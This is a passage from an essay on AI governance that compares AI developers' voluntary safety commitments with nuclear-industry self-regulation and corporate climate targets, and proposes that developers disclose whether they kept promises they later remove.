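Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, which makes them easier to watch. But King and Lenox noted that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear companies, whereas AI developers compete intensely. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. An industry body could not easily discipline a developer that believed it would lose its lead by complying, unless a government was prepared to act on the body's findings.

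Public attention may do more to hold AI developers to their promises than it did for most companies with climate targets. Journalists covered three of the 88 failed targets, whereas OpenAI drew criticism almost immediately when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. This applies mainly to promises the public can check, and a private promise to notify a government is more like the climate targets that disappeared.

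Jiang and colleagues propose that companies announce the results of their climate targets on fixed dates, as they already do with earnings. Similarly, whenever AI developers remove a promise, they could state whether they had kept it and whether they will continue the practice. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to say in February 2026 whether it had ever sent the US government a notice under its old policy, and whether it intended to send any in the future.
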